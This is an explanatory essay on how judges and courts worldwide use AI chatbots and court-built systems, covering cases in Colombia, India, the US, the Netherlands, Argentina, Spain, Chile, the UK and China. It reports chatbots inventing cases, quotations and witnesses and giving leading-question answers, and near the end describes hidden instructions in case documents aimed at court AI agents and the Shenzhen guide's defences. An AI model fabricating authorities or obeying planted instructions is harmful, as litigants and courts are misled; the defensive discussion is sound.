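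The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. When Jaitley and colleagues asked about specific tasks, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just reported using a listed tool. Three of the 15 had said they used one weekly. The researchers didn't define AI, so perhaps some judges don't count an AI feature inside Westlaw. The share of judges who use AI therefore ranges from 49% to 62%, depending on the question.

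About 40% of the judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some wrote that they did not know whether their staff used it. The researchers think judges are more likely to underestimate this use than to overestimate it. Nearly a quarter had no official policy on AI in chambers, and 45.5% said the court administration had given them no training. One judge avoids AI tools but receives research from a spouse who uses them.

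Some judges described errors that staff or colleagues had caught. One judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Of the 11 cases it cited, 10 were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used. Another judge heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified, the same kind of error that ChatGPT made in the New Mexico murder appeal.

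These errors apparently never reached a ruling. When legal research done with AI does affect a ruling, readers usually learn of it only if the judge discloses it or somebody checks the citations.

### Four questions to ChatGPT in Colombia

On January 30, 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla used it in a ruling on an autistic boy's health care. According to La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico con la ayuda de robot*, this was the first ruling in Colombia written with the help of AI. The boy's mother, who could not afford his therapy fees or travel to the clinic, had sued his health insurer through a tutela, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. She won in the first court, and the insurer appealed.

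Padilla asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child is exempt from therapy fees, whether courts should grant a tutela in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favorably in similar cases. ChatGPT answered mostly yes, but added that the outcome of a tutela depends on the facts. Padilla copied the questions and answers into his ruling and upheld the earlier ruling in the mother's favor.

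Asking whether courts should grant such claims goes beyond research and is, on the five-step scale, a request for a recommendation. The wording of all four questions also encouraged a yes, much as Schwartz's requests in Mata presupposed that helpful cases existed.

ChatGPT's answers were poor legal sources, even where the conclusion was right. It attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, but the Constitutional Court later based it on two other laws and a decree. ChatGPT also wrote that the court had decided similar cases favorably, but it named none that a reader could look up.

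The Corte Constitucional reviewed this use of ChatGPT in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). It withheld the names, but the date and facts match Padilla's ruling. A panel had at first declined the case, but the court took it after two of its judges and the national ombudsman pressed for a review. In March 2024 the court itself used ChatGPT to test Padilla's questions and the answers he had received.

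The court considered whether a judge or an AI had made the decision, and whether the ruling had proper reasons or was a product of hallucinations and bias. It found that in the ruling, the judge first stated his position, then set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and then resolved the dispute over fees before turning to ChatGPT. He also testified that he had already decided the case by then. The court concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced him and that he had not violated the right to due process.

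He had also respected the boy's privacy by entering no personal details. Although he had printed every question and answer, the court found that he had not fully met its standards of transparency and responsibility. It told judges to follow 12 principles, including verifying the output, keeping a human in control and never substituting AI for human reasoning. It also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, to publish guidance within four months. In September 2024 the Consejo sent the ruling and a plain-language guide to judicial staff across the country in its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

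A test based on whether the judge decided before asking ChatGPT is hard to apply. The order of paragraphs in a ruling may not match the order in which the judge reasoned. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and decided afterwards could write the same ruling, and has a strong incentive to testify that the decision came first. The test also gives little guidance to undecided judges, who are probably the most likely to ask ChatGPT.

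If Padilla had really made up his mind, it is unclear what the answers added. He said he wanted to save time writing rulings and would check the information first. Yet a reader could easily mistake the printed answers for independent support for his view. They came from leading questions and referred to a different law from the ones the Constitutional Court relied on.

The harm in this case was small. Another court had already reached the same result, and the Constitutional Court let the mother's win stand and gave her son broader transport coverage. The court was able to conduct its review because Padilla had disclosed exactly what he asked.

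### Four nonexistent judgments in India

There was no such disclosure in a property dispute in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports to the court, and the defendants objected to the report. In August 2025 the trial court rejected their objection, citing four judgments that did not exist. The citations looked like ordinary references to Supreme Court Cases, a series that reports the decisions of India's highest court. The Supreme Court's later order gives the year of one of them, "Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy", as 1071, which may be a typing error.

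The defendants told the state's High Court that the judgments were fake. The High Court agreed that AI had generated them and added a warning. Verdictum (2026), an Indian legal news site, quotes what appears to be this warning to trial courts to remain vigilant when they use AI in judgments. The High Court nevertheless considered the objection on its merits and upheld the trial court's decision in January 2026. The American appeals courts that dealt with faulty orders in Shahid, Torres, Payne and Contreras did not uphold any of them on the ground that the result was right.

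The defendants then went to the Supreme Court of India. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr*, an order of February 27, 2026, two judges wrote that they were concerned about how the decision was made, not the result. They declared that relying on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report, asked for the views of the government's top lawyers and the Bar Council of India, appointed a senior lawyer to assist them, and set March 10 as the next date.

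The order was interim and did not decide whether the trial court's ruling would stand or what consequences the judge would face. The declaration about misconduct came at the first hearing, before the other side had responded. On March 26, in an unrelated case, the same two judges said that nonexistent AI-generated judgments had become a problem of epidemic proportions, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*.

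Taken literally, the February declaration covers a judge who knew the citations were fake, one who trusted a chatbot, and one who signed a lawyer's draft without checking it. Those are very different degrees of fault. The declaration would also cover Judge Scott's order in Payne, although the Georgia Supreme Court was much milder toward her.

There is a good case for being strict, because a judge can look up a citation at least as easily as most lawyers can, and a litigant who receives a ruling based on fake law has to pay for an appeal to correct it. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs a ruling or the creator of the program should answer for its errors. The Indian judges clearly placed responsibility on the judge when they used the word "misconduct". But if every such error counts as misconduct, a judge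 who discovers one has a reason not to disclose its source. American courts at least treat lawyers more leniently when they confess promptly.

### Chatbots as dictionaries

Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on the federal appeals court in Atlanta, used chatbots to find out what words mean. Many American judges give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, the one most people would use, and they usually look for that meaning in dictionaries.

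The question first came up in the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's yard, and a child was injured on it. His insurer refused to defend him against the resulting lawsuit. The parties disputed whether the work was "landscaping", a word the policy did not define. The court decided against Snell on other grounds, because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment.

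Newsom agreed with that result but wrote a separate opinion describing the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping." Dictionary definitions differed on whether landscaping had to involve plants or improve how a place looks. Photographs of the trampoline gave him a gut feeling that it was not landscaping, but he could not explain why. He wondered aloud how ChatGPT would respond, and one of his clerks typed in the question.

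ChatGPT defined landscaping as changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and included paths and fences. Newsom then had someone ask it directly whether installing such a trampoline counted as landscaping, and it answered yes. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, answered that this depended on how broadly one defined the term and that there was no right or wrong answer.

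He later considered the direct question a mistake. He thought a model, like a dictionary, is useful for showing how people use a word, and that the judge should then apply that meaning to the facts. Models might do this well, he thought, because they learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing. He recommended that judges try different wordings and several models, publish all the questions and answers, and keep using dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation.

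Newsom acknowledged that models may underrepresent people who write little online. He noted that ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, although in parts of the United States it also means a knitted cap. He argued that hallucination is less of a risk when a model is asked about general usage than when it is asked for a specific fact. A model is probably less likely to invent a definition than a case, but a false definition is harder to expose because no database can show how most people use a word.

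About three months later, in United States v. Deleon, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) considered the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked Claude what the phrase ordinarily meant, then repeated the question and got a slightly different answer. The difference worried him because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time.

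So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The wording varied, but all 30 answers described restraint through bodily contact or an object or device, such as handcuffs. That supported his view that pointing a gun at someone does not count as physical restraint. The judges still upheld Deleon's longer sentence because the court's earlier decisions required it.

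Newsom came to see the variation as a strength. He reasoned that if he asked people in the street to define the phrase, their answers would also differ in wording but share a common core. The comparison is limited, because getting ten answers from one model is more like asking the same person ten times. Those answers show how consistent the model is, not how many people would agree with it. Answers from three different models are not independent either, since many models are trained on the same large collections of web pages.

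### Replies to Newsom

AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* praised Newsom's first opinion for its even account of the benefits and drawbacks of using generative AI to interpret ordinary meaning. Researchers who tested the idea were more critical. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put questions about ordinary meaning to a range of models, each with two possible answers. The models' answers often changed with how the researchers asked the question. They matched human judgments only moderately at best, and the larger models trained to follow instructions did better than the others.

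The paper strongly cautions judges against asking a model to settle what a word means. Newsom had proposed using a model only as one source among several, but the results are still a problem for his method. In Deleon he used the same wording for all 30 queries, despite his own earlier advice to vary it, so he could not have noticed this kind of inconsistency.

Models can also change their answer when the wording of the question stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) gave leading models 500 difficult legal disputes and asked each model 20 times which of the two sides should win. Every model tested chose different winners for the same dispute in some cases, whereas Newsom's answers differed mostly in phrasing. If a model favors the plaintiff in 14 of the 20 runs, a judge who asks only once has a 30% chance of getting the opposite answer, with no sign that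 the answer could vary.

The models in that test are now old, and newer ones may well give more consistent answers. A consistent answer can still be wrong, though. In the South, "toboggan" can mean a knit cap, and ChatGPT could define it as a sled every time, so a judge there who relied on it would miss the local meaning.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. A judge would ordinarily compare rival definitions, weigh policy considerations and explain the choice. ChatGPT's "yes" on the trampoline fits this criticism because it left out the disagreement in the dictionaries that had troubled Newsom. Bard's answer fits it less well because it gave a broad and a narrow definition and noted that they led to opposite results. That described the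 problem better but did not bring Newsom closer to resolving it.

Newsom's use of chatbots was still among the more careful. He published his questions, listed the weaknesses of his method and did not let the answers decide either case. The risk is greater when a judge asks one model once, gets a confident answer and does not mention it. Lawyers are still interested in using models this way. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an August 2026 article in *Colorado Lawyer*, examines whether courts can use them to interpret insurance policies.

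### Facts for a solar panel dispute

A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help estimate damages in a case where a homeowner claimed that his neighbors' roof extension had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. The two sides had not provided enough information to calculate the loss precisely, so the judge estimated it, according to FLIB's *Judge uses ChatGPT*. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*, a Dutch article on AI in civil courts, reports that in the June 2024 judgment the judge relied partly on ChatGPT for the average electricity price and also used it for the panels' lifespan.

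The technology site Tweakers noticed the passage after the court published the judgment in July. Legal IT Insider's *Dutch judge causes storm by using ChatGPT for fact checking in judgment* (2024) quotes fact-checking expert Henk van Ess as "shocked by so much incompetence". According to LegalTechTalk's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*, a court spokesman replied that ChatGPT had been only one of several sources and had not determined the outcome.

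Even if the figures did not determine who won, they could substantially change the amount awarded. If the shade reduces the panels' output by 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, and the panels would have lasted another 15 years, the owner's loss is 1,000 × 0.30 × 15, or €4,500. If they would have lasted 20 years, the loss rises to €6,000.

Both figures are easy to find elsewhere, for instance from a manufacturer or a statistics office. The larger problem is that the parties may have first seen them in the judgment. Judges are supposed to know the law and can look for precedents that neither side cited, but facts normally come from the parties, who can challenge each other's evidence. If neither neighbor had proposed the lifespan that ChatGPT gave, neither had a chance to show that these panels were older or better made than average.

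Some American judges also use AI to look up facts. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, one judge listed "fact research" among their uses, and another described using AI in chambers for background on controlled substances, technology and investigative techniques. General background may be harmless, and judges were already looking things up in encyclopedias and search engines before chatbots. But a chatbot's account of how a drug works or how police trace a phone could affect whether the judge believes a witness. Unlike the Dutch homeowner, the parties would not know the judge had consulted it unless the ruling mentioned it.

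## Judgments drafted with a chatbot

The Dutch judge mentioned ChatGPT in his judgment, so the neighbors could at least see where his figures came from. In four other cases, a chatbot's output went into a ruling or draft ruling and nobody told the parties. Lawyers noticed errors in two American orders in the summer of 2025. In a robbery conviction in Argentina and a judgment in Spain, the chatbot use was evident because the judges had left parts of their chatbot conversations in the text.

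### Two American orders

Investors sued the drug company CorMedix, and the defendants asked Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey to dismiss the case. His opinion was docketed on June 30, 2025. On July 22 a lawyer for the defendants sent him a list of errors, which Senator Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated in a letter that October. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including one that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It attributed other quotations to court decisions that do not contain them. It also described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them, a serious mistake in a ruling on such a motion.

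The next day Neals said that the opinion had been "entered in error" and told the clerk's office to take it off the docket. On August 19 he issued a new opinion denying the defendants' motion.

Neals (2025) explained in his reply to the senator's inquiry that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Neals had forbidden generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally, and the intern's law school also banned it. His chambers normally put drafts through several rounds of review, in which software checks the citations and clerks verify the results. This draft was docketed before that review took place.

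Neals mentioned only research, but research alone does not explain the two quotations falsely attributed to the defendants. An intern looking for precedents would have no reason to ask ChatGPT what the company had said. ChatGPT may also have summarized the facts or written part of the draft.

On July 20, three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until the court can hold a full hearing. A teachers' union and others had challenged a state law against diversity programs in public education. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket.

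The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order on July 23. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists, among the two judges' errors, misquotations of state law and references to people who did not appear in the case. The CorMedix lawyer had not complained of either, so both were presumably in Wingate's order.

On August 1 Wingate called the mistakes "clerical", and Reuters reported three days later that he would not explain them. He acknowledged the AI use only on October 21, three months after the order, in response to the Senate inquiry. Neals had acknowledged AI use in his chambers the day before, but an anonymous source had already told reporters about it.

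### Whether the cause was human error

Neals blamed "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight". Both are right that people put the drafts on the docket, and that a clerk could have found the errors by comparing the drafts with their sources. But skipping the review did this kind of damage only because the drafts contained invented material. An ordinary unfinished opinion might have typing errors and missing sections, but probably not made-up quotations.

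The two letters are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they share much of their wording and so are not independent accounts. Both judges describe "several levels of review", and each writes of his own ruling, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Both addressed their letters to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, for him to pass on to Grassley, so someone there may have helped with the text.

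Neither judge explained who put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it. Grassley had asked Neals what review took place before the opinion came out and what caused each error, and Neals answered only in general terms. The CorMedix opinion also stayed on the docket for more than three weeks, which is odd. If Neals and his clerks believed they still had a draft to finish, somebody should have noticed that the docket already showed a decision.

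The normal review might have missed some of the errors anyway. Software can flag a quotation that does not appear in the cited decision, but someone has to read the case documents to check what a company said. Reviewers have less reason to do this if they don't know that AI produced part of the draft. Wingate's new rule that staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft would likewise expose an invented precedent but not an invented person. His other new rule, an independent review by a second law clerk, could catch both.

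Neals called the episode "most unfortunate and unforeseeable". It is hard to accept that he could not have foreseen it, because the Mata case had been in the news two years earlier and he had already banned AI in his chambers, presumably to prevent errors like these. He now has a written ban.

Both judges said they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, without giving details. In his letter, Grassley had argued that judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers they sanction. After the judges replied, he praised them for admitting their mistakes and called for permanent rules to replace the federal courts' interim guidance. The Fifth Circuit appeals court moved the Mississippi case to a different judge in October 2026.

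### Removing the orders from public view

Both judges took their faulty rulings off the public docket, saying that lawyers and self-represented litigants might otherwise rely on them. Wingate said he would not put his back.

That worry is realistic, since two legal databases briefly included the invented Varghese decision. But a clear notice on the first page would also have warned readers, and it would have let them see what had gone wrong. Appeals courts routinely vacate rulings without removing them from the record.

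The clerks' offices keep copies of both rulings, as the rules on court records require. The defendants had attached the CorMedix opinion to their letter, and someone attached Wingate's order to a later motion. Outsiders can read the originals only if they know to look for these attachments.

Both judges wrote that they had "maintained transparency" because the docket shows that a ruling was removed, but the docket does not show what was wrong with it. Grassley complained that the new CorMedix opinion did not mention the old one. Neals corrected him by quoting a footnote in which the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. Grassley's complaint was still partly fair, because the footnote mentions neither the false quotations nor AI.

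The correspondence also contains small errors. A footnote in Grassley's letter wrongly names Wingate as the CorMedix judge, and Wingate twice gave his own case a number from 2021 instead of 2025. These errors are harmless, but both offices presumably checked letters on this subject with some care, so several levels of review do not guarantee accuracy.

### A robbery conviction in Esquel

In Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge sitting alone convicted a man of stealing 400 dollars and 2,000 pesos from a home. In a written ruling issued on June 4, 2025, he sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison. The case depended heavily on footage from cameras near the home. A police officer had recognized the man in it, and an expert had compared the images with photographs of him and his gray Renault Clio.

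The defense wanted the judge to exclude both the footage and the expert's report. It had seen no record of how the police obtained the footage, and the date on the expert's report differed from the examination date the defense had been given. The judge rejected these objections in point IV of his ruling. A line just above that point translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

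The three appeal judges noticed the line themselves, according to the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *PROVINCIA DEL CHUBUT c/ P.R.A* (2025). The defense's appeal challenged the evidence and the penalty. On October 15, more than four months after the ruling, the judges annulled the conviction on their own initiative. They ordered a new trial before a different judge, barred the prosecution from showing video that it had failed to play at the first trial, and referred the trial judge to the province's highest court for possible discipline.

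The appeal judges differed somewhat on what the line proved. Carina Estefanía thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision. She also pointed out that the passage names people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had given the chatbot confidential information. Martín Zacchino stressed that the province's directives allow judges to use AI if they check its output and make the decision themselves. He objected that nobody could tell whether the trial judge had used the chatbot to polish his own text or to produce the answer. Hernán Dal Verme asked whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier conviction, which could have biased its reasoning about the evidence.

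Zacchino and Dal Verme were also troubled by the words "without citations". The trial judge had apparently told the chatbot to leave out citations, which left readers unable to look up the authorities behind the argument.

The passage describes the footage as evidence that was "presented and reproduced". This appears to be false, since Zacchino noted that the prosecution never played the footage at the trial. Either the judge or the chatbot could have made this mistake.

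The trial judge had probably decided the case before he used the chatbot. He had announced the verdict aloud after the trial, including his conclusion that both pieces of evidence were valid. But Dal Verme checked the record of that announcement and found no reasons for the conclusion. So the only reasons the defendant received were in the passage the chatbot generated.

### What the Superior Tribunal held

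The prosecutors appealed. In *PROV. DEL CHUBUT c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, signed by five judges on March 13, 2026, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut revoked the annulment and canceled the new trial. It sent the man's appeal to a new panel in Esquel, which must rule on his lawyer's original objections. The tribunal did not decide whether the conviction was sound.

Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a ruling only if the defect seriously affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The Superior Tribunal held that a breach of the AI directives does not meet this test by itself, although judges have a duty to follow them. The test is also not met merely because nobody can reconstruct how the judge produced the text. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge has given. The deliberation behind them is secret, and a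 judge does not have to list the materials that helped. In the tribunal's view, the Esquel judges should have accepted that the reasons were the trial judge's own.

This view fits ordinary practice, in which judges sign text that clerks and lawyers have written and appeal courts seldom ask who wrote each paragraph. A defendant can challenge weak reasons whether or not a chatbot helped to write them. A new trial also makes victims and witnesses testify again, perhaps because of a defect that did not affect the outcome.

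The weak point is the assumption that the trial judge had made the reasons his own. The Superior Tribunal itself wrote that human control must be real, critical and completed before a ruling comes out. A judge who signs a page containing a chatbot's remark to its user has probably not read that page carefully. The appeal judges could see this from the ruling without speculating about his thoughts.

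The five judges also did not address Zacchino's point about the footage. If the trial judge relied on the mistaken belief that the court had seen it, that could be the concrete harm the five judges found missing. The new panel can probably still consider this, since the defense had complained that the prosecution never showed the footage.

When Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether Judge Padilla had made up his mind before he asked ChatGPT, it had the whole exchange because he had printed it in his ruling. In Chubut, the losing side now has very little to challenge if a judge discloses nothing, though the judge can still be disciplined. The Superior Tribunal revoked only the annulment and the new trial, so the trial judge's disciplinary referral apparently still stands.

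### The Spanish fine

A magistrate on a Spanish provincial court also forgot to delete some of his prompts and ChatGPT's answers from a text he had produced with the chatbot. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), which cites the newspaper El Español, reports that he gave ChatGPT the case files and presented the resulting text to his fellow judges as his own analysis. Accounts differ on whether the text was a draft or a ruling he had already filed. It is unclear from them who noticed the leftover conversation or how long that took.

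The chronology is also unclear from the press coverage. On January 28, 2026, the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spanish judges, approved an instruction that limits them to authorized AI tools. In the magistrate's case, Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary charges, proposed a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine, while the public prosecutor's office wanted the case closed. The council's disciplinary commission then chose a €1,000 fine by majority vote.

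OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports the fine under the date April 27. On May 16, apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) still described the case as undecided. The apd.cat account was most likely out of date, since it describes the stage just before the fine. None of these reports gives the judgment's date, so the magistrate may have written it before the January instruction.

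This gap matters less because the commission based the fine on an older rule. Article 418.8 of Spain's law on the judiciary makes it a serious offense for judges to reveal, outside official channels, facts they learned through their work. The magistrate broke this rule by giving case data to ChatGPT.

Gonzalo Conde had wanted a more serious finding, "unacceptable ignorance" in performing judicial functions. He argued that the magistrate had evaded his duty to judge and that the judgment only appeared to have reasons. According to ZOL FM, the commission rejected the harsher penalty because it found the magistrate had used AI to support his work, not to replace it.

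Disclosure is also much easier to prove than delegation. The commission only had to establish that he had entered the data, not how much of the judgment he had thought through himself. But he would have committed the offense even if the draft had been flawless. If he had used an authorized system that kept the data private, he would presumably have avoided this charge, however carelessly he read the result.

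The same charge might not have applied to the American cases, because Neals and Wingate both told the Senate that their staff had entered no confidential information. Their orders still contained worse errors than any reported in the Spanish judgment.

### Judges who are open about using AI

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, is open about drafting with AI. He decides the case first and then has the software write a draft. In the Northwestern survey, very few federal judges said they draft with AI.

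If judges decide a case before prompting a model, they keep the model from determining who wins. A ruling from Chile suggests how a model otherwise could. On October 6, 2026, an appeals court panel in Santiago signed a decision about an unpaid debt of some $54,600, and the file still contained the prompt. La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026) reports that the prompt instructed the system to act as an appeals judge and write the reasoning for "[rejecting/upholding]" the appeal. This looks like a reusable template from which the user was supposed to delete one of the two words. If nobody did, the outcome was left to the model.

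The Santiago panel upheld the lower court's ruling. It told the broadcaster Bío Bío that it had issued a correction and given the relator, the court lawyer who presents cases to the judges, 24 hours to report on the document. The use of AI became known within four days, much faster than in Esquel.

Judges sometimes change their minds while writing a judgment because they find that their reasons do not support the result. A language model can write fluent reasons for either side, so a judge who chooses the result but only edits a generated draft may never notice that the decision is weak.

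Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals in the UK, used AI for a smaller task in Evans v HMRC (2025). He had to rule on a request by taxpayers for documents from the tax authority, and he used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's own secure system, to summarize the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research.

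McNall explained all this in the decision, although he had no general duty to do so. He also said the case suited this approach because both sides had argued in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth.

The taxpayers and the tax authority were well placed to notice if a summary had left out something important, because they knew their own arguments and knew that AI had summarized them. Either side could check whether the decision dealt with its main points.

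| Case | What AI did | Had the judge already decided? | How the AI use became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix | Legal research, perhaps some drafting | Unknown | Press reports, then the judge's reply to a senator |
| Mississippi order | Drafting from docket material | Unknown | The judge's reply to a senator |
| Esquel | Rewrote or composed the reasons on disputed evidence | Probably | Leftover chatbot text |
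| Spain | Drafted a judgment | Unknown | Leftover prompts and answers |
| Santiago | Drafted the reasoning | Unknown | Leftover prompt |
| Rodriguez | Drafts rulings | Yes | The judge is open about it |
| McNall | Summarized documents | Probably not | The decision itself |

Whether the judge decided the case before drafting with a chatbot does not fully distinguish the failures from the disclosed uses, since the Esquel judge had already announced his verdict. Who used the chatbot does not matter much either. Neals did not know that his intern had used ChatGPT, but the judges in Esquel and Spain used a chatbot themselves and still overlooked its remarks.

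McNall differed from them mainly in how he checked and disclosed his use of AI. He knew which text came from AI, had the original documents, and stated in a public decision that he had compared the two. A judge who expects the losing side to read such a statement has a strong reason to make sure it is true. Rodriguez's openness may have a similar effect, but a weaker one if the parties can't tell which rulings began as AI drafts.

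However, how the cases became known skews the comparison. The failures came to light through errors or leftover text, whereas Rodriguez and McNall chose to disclose their use of AI. The table therefore leaves out judges who use AI carefully and never mention it, as well as careless judges who delete the chatbot's remarks before signing. Estefanía wrote that the appeal judges in Esquel would never have discovered the trial judge's use of AI without the one leftover line.

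## AI systems built by courts in China, Brazil and elsewhere

Some judiciaries have built or commissioned their own AI systems, which lets them choose what the software reads and keep case data on their own networks. The Spanish magistrate who gave case files to ChatGPT, by contrast, used a tool that his court did not control. China has probably gone furthest with such systems. Its courts accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026).

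### What a smart court is

In China, a "smart court" runs much of its work through connected software, from accepting complaints to supervising judges. The China Story's *Smart Courts* notes that the term is hard to define, partly because practice differs from court to court. Officials now prefer the term "digital courts". According to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026), a current priority of the top court's president is a single national platform for supervising each case from start to finish.

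With electronic filing, people submit complaints online and software processes them. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork and court documents, cites litigants who said that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unusual claims. A judge may never see a claim that the software rejects for lacking the expected words.

Other tools do one narrow job. An article on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes a system that draws on more than 103,000 registered artworks to help judges decide whether a picture is original. Much of this software searches, sorts or predicts, and only the newer systems generate text.

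### Shanghai's 206 system

The "206" system in Shanghai covers criminal cases. It is named after the date of the meeting that launched it, February 6, 2017, and was developed by the speech-recognition company iFlytek with the city's courts. It began as a check on evidence. The software compares a case file with the evidence normally required for that type of crime, and flags missing items and contradictions. For example, if a witness saw the suspect at nine in the evening but the police report records him as under arrest at seven, the discrepancy should be explained before the trial.

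The system has since taken on a larger role. Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, writing in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, explain that it finds similar past cases and recommends a sentence based on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Prosecutors may show a suspect the prediction while negotiating a guilty plea. For instance, they might say that three to five years is likely and that pleading guilty now would bring the lower end. Such plea cases make up 87% of criminal cases in China. Defense lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it.

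In data that Wu and Lin obtained from Shanghai's prosecution service, cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences prosecutors recommended with AI assistance and 65.6% of those recommended without it.

The higher acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were better, or that judges were following the same software, since the system assists them as well as prosecutors. Prosecutors may also have used the system more often in routine cases, which are quicker and less disputed anyway.

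### Similar-case search and deviation warnings

Chinese courts began by giving judges similar past cases for reference. The Diplomat (2019) reported that many local courts were developing software to do this, and that some had tried an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differed significantly from those cases.

Luo describes a stricter arrangement in which judges must now search for similar cases before they rule, and some platforms issue an alert when a draft departs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines. A few platforms also propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead.

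Suppose a judge plans a three-month sentence for a man who stole medicine for his daughter, when most thefts of that value have brought six to ten months. After the alert, the judge can still impose the lighter sentence but must write an explanation for superiors, which a seven-month sentence would not require.

Shanghai's digital court project started in 2023 with supervision software that flags flaws in cases, and its next phase will add tools to help judges with their work, according to a tender document from the Shanghai High People's Court, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*. Jia (2024), in *论数字法院*, describes continuous quality checks and risk warnings as a central feature of digital courts but insists that the judge's position must not change.

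### One case through the Shenzhen system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built a system based on language models in 2024. It covers 85 judicial procedures, from filing and document review to hearings and document preparation, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026).

In May 2026, the court and three research institutions issued *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide that lists suitable work for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own. If a fish supplier sues a Shenzhen restaurant over an unpaid bill, for example, an agent can enter the parties' details after filing and send the papers to the restaurant.

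Next, AI can sort and summarize the invoices, delivery notes and messages in the file, but the restaurant claims that a third of the fish was spoiled, and the judge has to decide which evidence to accept. At the hearing, software can produce the transcript, a common use of AI in Chinese courts according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), but the judge still has to hear both sides and find the facts.

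The judge then decides who should win. Liu and Li (2024) studied this stage in Shenzhen in *How do judges use large language models?* and found that the judge regularly makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This counts as drafting on the five-step scale. The court's president, Zhao Juhua, told Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, that the judge makes the ruling and is responsible for it.

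Meng and Liu's guide would make some of these steps compulsory. Judges would have to decide on the evidence, the facts, the law and the result themselves, and the software would have to stop for human confirmation at every key decision. If a judge types only "generate the judgment", the system should block the request and not even suggest a ruling. This block should catch requests like the Santiago prompt, with its "[rejecting/upholding]".

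The guide also covers manipulation by the parties. The restaurant could hide an instruction to the model in a scanned receipt, much like the white text that English judges are warned about. The guide therefore generally bars agents from working directly from raw case documents, and the court must first extract the relevant information in structured form. The system should flag invented statutes and cases in the parties' filings. It should also keep each case's data separate, because an agent with a long memory could carry a false precedent from one case into the next.

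These are sensible precautions, but the guide gives no test results, so it does not show how reliably the Shenzhen system blocks a forbidden request or detects an invented case.

### The rule that AI may assist but not decide

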